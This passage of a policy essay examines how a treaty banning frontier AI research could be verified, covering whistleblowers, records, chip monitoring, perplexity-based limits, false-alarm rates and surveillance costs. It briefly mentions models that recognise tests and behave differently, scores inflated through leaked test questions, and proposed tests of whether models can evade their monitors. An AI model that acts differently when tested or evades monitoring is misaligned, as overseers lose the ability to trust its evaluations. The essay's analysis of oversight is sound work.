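Whistleblowers are more useful because they can describe the work and where it happens. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying this model and offering asylum to informants and their families. But a secret government project pays no penalties, so the treaty organisation would probably have to fund the rewards itself. Some reports would come from people who had a grudge or had misunderstood which research the treaty prohibits, but if a report names a building, inspectors could go there to check.

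A large project is much more likely than a small one to have an employee who reports it. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% with 200 employees (1 − 0.99^200) and just under 10% with ten. Governments choose people for secret work partly because they are unlikely to talk, so the real chances may be lower.

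According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whistleblower protections could also let employees credibly confirm what their employer says about its work. If staff could safely report a violation and nobody did, that would be some evidence of compliance, but only weak evidence if the team was small and loyal.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But that official would also hear any confession, which gives the researcher a good reason not to confess. Lie detectors wouldn't prove whether the researcher is lying, because scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. A researcher may also be nervous for an unrelated reason, such as having talked to a competitor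 about a job.

### Records

It is difficult to do research without keeping records such as code, experiment logs and meeting notes, so a search of a team's computers may reveal a violation that nobody would admit. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right, so a strong legal power to inspect may not lead to many searches.

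For declared organisations, Scher proposes that AI software read all the code and research documents and report only the relevant findings, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. In principle, an inspector from a rival country would learn of a violation without learning how the algorithm works. But inspectors would have to make sure that the software had seen everything and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it, and the finding itself may give a rival a useful hint.

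Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their own algorithmic progress every few months. Those measurements may be the most useful record, because inspectors with access to them could see whether the compute-efficiency gain kept rising after the research was supposed to stop. A rise could still be innocent, for example if engineers had fixed a bug or adopted a method that everyone knew before the ban.

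Even honest records can be hard to interpret. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research, which is a harder question than whether any prohibited research took place. Still, inspectors would need much clearer evidence to prove a violation to a hostile government.

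Records are easy to delete unless safeguards are already in place. Scher mentions a ledger in which a company cryptographically signs its code as it works, so that inspectors can audit it later. A missing entry would be suspicious, though a server crash could also cause one. The ledger would not show work that someone did on a private laptop and never entered.

### Money and chips

Intelligence agencies already follow money, and Scher proposes that they look for payments for chip rentals and staff. Banks and cloud companies would see these payments first. But companies also rent chips to forecast the weather, design drugs and answer customers' questions, and a payment doesn't show what the chips were used for.

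The amounts can also be small. A search that takes 10^21 FLOP, enough for about half the innovations Barnett studied, costs about $2,000 at $3 an hour per H100, which would not draw a bank's attention. Testing a method at 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million at the same rate, which is easier to spot. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so developers who want to be sure of a result have a reason to spend more.

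If the experiments run on monitored chips, inspectors could use software to sort the jobs by power draw, memory use and who is running them. Cloud companies sell similar tools for detecting customers' machines hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. A treaty that banned all new training would make the sorting fairly easy, because the software would only have to tell training from running a finished model. Scher thinks most realistic definitions of prohibited research would be harder to enforce this way. A thousand short training runs with slightly different settings might come from someone searching for a better optimizer or from a hospital tuning a model that reads X-rays.

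None of this works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, and calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for verification, because a covert project could use them to run experiments and to run AI models that generate ideas for further experiments.

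### Unfamiliar methods in a monitored run

A covert team with a small cluster may eventually want a large one. Under Scher's proposal for checking training code, anyone who wanted to train on a monitored cluster would have to submit their code, and inspectors, probably using AI, would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. If the team tried to use its secret optimizer in a large run, the inspectors might recognise it as new.

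This check detects the use of an idea, possibly years after its discovery. A team that trains only on its own hidden chips never has to submit anything. Scher accepts this and argues that the check is still worthwhile because it would keep new methods off the largest computers. If most gains depend on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues think, the violator would then lose much of the benefit of those methods.

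To recognise a new method, inspectors need to know which methods were already in use, and companies have never published much of that information. If a developer said it had used an unfamiliar technique since before the treaty, inspectors might have no way to tell whether this was true. Every developer could be required to deposit its code on the day the treaty came into force, but companies would be very reluctant, since the deposit would contain most of the industry's secrets and every intelligence agency would want to read it. They could instead deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint of each program and reveal the program itself if a dispute arose.

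The check might miss improvements to data. A better filter for training text doesn't have to appear in the training code, because the developer can run it elsewhere and submit only the finished text. Patel and Han found that in small models, better data saved more compute than better recipes, so the check could miss what may be the larger source of progress. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm which data a developer used to train a model, but Scher says these methods aren't ready for inspectors to use. Even with a reliable method, someone would have to judge whether one collection of text was an illegal improvement on another. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as a limit on the amount of AI-written text.

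The weights of a finished model reveal some methods better than others. Anyone who has the files for an open-weight model can see its architecture, because the model can't run without that information. The files don't normally show which optimizer adjusted the parameters or how the developer chose the training text. An expert might find subtler signs, as Stevens did with the Flame certificate. But he had spent years studying that kind of attack, while a new training method would be unfamiliar to everyone except the people who had found it.

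### Publications and silence

Scher expects that academics who object to the ban might violate it openly by posting their results or organising meetings, and anyone could find these by reading public sources. The IAEA already collects scientific papers for its nuclear inspections, but a paper's purpose can be hard to judge, as with the Iranian papers on neutron calculations.

A sudden silence, of the kind Flyorov noticed in 1942, would be even harder to interpret under a treaty. *Article VIII*, in a draft treaty closely related to the one by Scher and colleagues, would forbid anyone to publish or teach prohibited research, so everyone who obeyed would stop publishing it at once. It would be more unusual for a group to stop publishing on subjects that were still legal. The group might have joined a secret project, but it might also have lost its funding or sold its work to a company that keeps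 everything confidential.

### Capability, price and speed

Products are the easiest traces for outsiders to see. Scher suggests testing AI models regularly for unexplained gains. If a treaty holds compute steady and stops research, models shouldn't be improving, so a clear improvement suggests that somebody has broken a limit. But developers can raise an old model's score by giving it better tools or more time on each question, or by training it on leaked test questions. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Scher concludes that a surprising score can justify only further investigation.

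Analysts also have difficulty telling whether an improvement came from software or from more computing. Epoch AI's method for separating the two works only if the figures for training compute are right. Suppose a new model would have taken 10^27 FLOP with last year's methods. If the developer used 10^26 FLOP but analysts think it used 3 × 10^26, they will calculate a compute-efficiency gain of 3.3 instead of 10 and miss most of the software progress.

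Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms. Thousands of people use these models every day and analysts study them closely, but the estimate was corrected only when the company volunteered the information.

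backslashN's Shortform (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, described the news as "really bad" for most agreements based on compute, because a capable model may need fewer chips than their designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, replied that Anthropic had said "most" and that its largest models might well have used more. That is a fair point about the frontier, but a covert project might be satisfied with a smaller model. McCandlish drew the practical conclusion that regulators should lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has recommended since June.

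Falling prices are a tempting sign of software progress because companies publish them. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate on a single test can be far from that average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall.

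A price combines at least three things:

price = computing needed per answer × cost of that computing ÷ (1 − profit margin).

An outsider who sees only the price can't tell how much of a fall came from software. Better software reduces the computing needed, but better or cheaper hardware also reduces the cost of that computing, and competition may reduce the seller's margin. Suppose the price falls 13-fold in a year while computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper, roughly the average yearly fall implied by Karpathy's comparison of 2019 and 2026. If the margin doesn't change, software accounts for a factor of 13 / 1.4, or about 9.3. If the seller cut its margin from 60% to 20%, that alone halved the price, and software accounts for a factor of only about 4.6. If the seller raised its margin from 20% to 60%, software accounts for a factor of about 19.

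Even the right answer would concern only the computing needed to run a model, which can fall without any change in the computing needed to train one. For example, a developer might have distilled a large model into a small one using methods that were widely known before the treaty. Faster responses are also ambiguous, since a company can speed up its service by buying newer chips or letting fewer customers share each one. A covert project that sells nothing also has no prices to monitor.

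### When AI systems do the research

Many of the better traces exist because research needs people, and people may talk. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few or no expert researchers, so there would be hardly anyone to recruit, interview or offer a reward. At the 1% annual chance per person used above, a project with three people would have about a 3% chance of being reported in a given year.

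Prime Intellect's agents made 10,000 training runs. A human team doing the same work would have exchanged many messages, and its members might have complained to friends about the hours.

Automated research does leave one new trace, because models usually produce text as they work, while a human researcher can keep an idea in their head, as Cocks did overnight. Inspectors could require software that reads this text on monitored chips and looks for prohibited research. Many AI companies already scan their customers' use in a similar way for other purposes. Scher also points out that people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of humans.

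But users may disguise the work, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover nearly all the world's chips to be confident of finding it. Scher instead suggests stopping developers from building models that can do the research. One suggested rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and limit the model's score on tests of AI research. Another would let chips run only approved models. Film and music companies have tried similar locks on their files for decades, with poor results. These rules would also have to come early, because people who have already downloaded a capable model can keep using it for research on hidden chips.

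### From a suspicion to a finding

A trace that sounds reliable can still produce mostly false alarms, because few organisations would be cheating. Suppose 10,000 organisations have the staff and chips for AI research, and ten of them are hiding a project. Suppose also that some trace, such as unusual chip rentals, appears in 90% of the organisations with hidden projects and 2% of the others. Inspectors would flag nine of the ten cheaters and about 200 innocent organisations, so only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

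A second trace with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Inspectors who investigate only organisations with both traces would keep about eight of the nine real cases (90%) and about four of the 200 false ones (2%), so about two thirds of the remaining cases would be real. Each trace is 45 times as likely in a guilty organisation as in an innocent one (90 divided by 2), so each multiplies the odds of guilt by 45. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 22 with the first trace, and reach about 2 to 1 with the second.

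These error rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them and on the assumption of independence.

| What the inspectors look for | Covert projects flagged | Innocent organisations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Both of two independent traces | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Both traces, when half the organisations that falsely show one also show the other | 8 | 100 | 7% |
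| Both of two independent traces that each appear in only 30% of covert projects | 1 | 4 | 18% |
| Either of two independent traces | 10 | 396 | 2% |

Two traces are independent here if having one doesn't make the other more likely, both among innocent organisations and among guilty ones. Hiring and chip rentals would be far from independent. A start-up that has just raised money for a lawful product will do both, so the second trace adds little to the first. A whistleblower's report and an odd reading from a power meter are less likely to share an innocent explanation, so together they would be more convincing.

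The same problem affects guilty projects. A government that hides its chip purchases well will probably hide its recruitment too. If the tenth project avoids leaving one trace because its security is excellent, it is likely to avoid leaving the others, and inspectors could check for five traces and still miss the project they may most need to find.

When two thirds of flags are real, a flag may be enough to justify a visit by inspectors, but it isn't enough to accuse a government of breaking a treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, where they could examine equipment and question employees. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. This seems about right for a large run in a building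 where inspectors already work, but they would first need a reason to visit a site in another city where somebody had tested an idea on eight chips.

### Limiting what models can do instead

A government could avoid much of this detective work by ignoring research and limiting the capability of the models it leads to. Inspectors would then test the models and wouldn't have to decide which ideas were new. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that OpenAI and its competitors base their limits on perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th token a probability of p_i before seeing it,

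loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear when log perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural, as is usual. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Then they would agree on the next limit.

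A limit of this kind would cover any progress that improves prediction, whether it came from chips, data or a secret optimizer. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, thought it much better than a limit on compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit doesn't measure.

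One technical difficulty, probably solvable, is that companies divide text into tokens differently (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,500, its loss per token is 0.67, and its model appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead would make the two results equal. Companies would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

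Kaplan's objections for Anthropic are more serious. As noted earlier, loss does not account for the second stage of training, and this omission has a large effect in practice. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
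| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 is far more capable, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would encourage companies to build smaller models and train them harder in the second stage, which might make them less safe. By contrast, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but gains in measured capability did not speed up to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

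Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under the limit on perplexity. Ivanov fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35 to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace. Ivanov says it may not hold, and a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

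Developers could also use perplexity to make a model look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as any other model. Inspectors would spot that trick immediately, but there may be others that they wouldn't.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that nobody else can use. These measurements would account for reinforcement learning, but they would require much more access than measuring perplexity does. The research speedup would also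 be hard to estimate, as METR found when it tried to answer a similar question at Anthropic.

Any limit on capability also lets ideas accumulate. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies would keep finding better algorithms while they waited below the limit. If a rival stole those algorithms, the slowdown would probably end suddenly, with everyone able to build something much stronger than before. Stein-Perlman would therefore rather limit the compute companies can use. A limit on capability is still attractive for a group of known companies willing to open their models to testing, but not as a defence against covert projects.

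*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two countries' governments could check in cooperation. It starts from the idea that a broad aim must be turned into a concrete claim that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. This works well for a claim that a certain model scored below a certain limit, or that a certain data centre ran only certain jobs, but no set of models, buildings or logs would be enough to confirm that nobody in either country has discovered a better optimizer.

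### Surveillance and the freedom to do research

Checking a ban on research means watching researchers. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where people can't bring their phones, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Inspectors who read researchers' messages to look for optimizers, for example, would also see what they say about their government. Well-meaning officials might also cause harm by applying the rules badly.

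The definition of prohibited research makes this worse. *Article VIII* covers research that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A treaty body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban, and could change the definitions later. Nobody could then fund, supervise or teach the banned work. A lecturer might be unsure whether a new lesson on optimizers was legal and would probably drop it to be safe, and counts of violations would not include that loss.

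Supporters can reply that the monitoring would affect relatively few people, because only tens of thousands have the relevant skills. This is the best argument for a narrow system, but it gets weaker as AI systems take over the work, since anyone with a few chips and a capable model then becomes a possible violator. Supporters can also start with the least intrusive methods, such as a confidential phone line for whistleblowers, which takes away hardly anyone's privacy. Automated review could also protect privacy if people read code and messages only when the software finds a problem. At the error rates used above, investigators would still examine about 200 innocent organisations based on a single trace, so the effect on privacy would depend heavily on what an investigation involves.

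The American government has restricted ideas before. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. But it is unclear how far American courts would allow such restrictions to go. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates the right to free speech.
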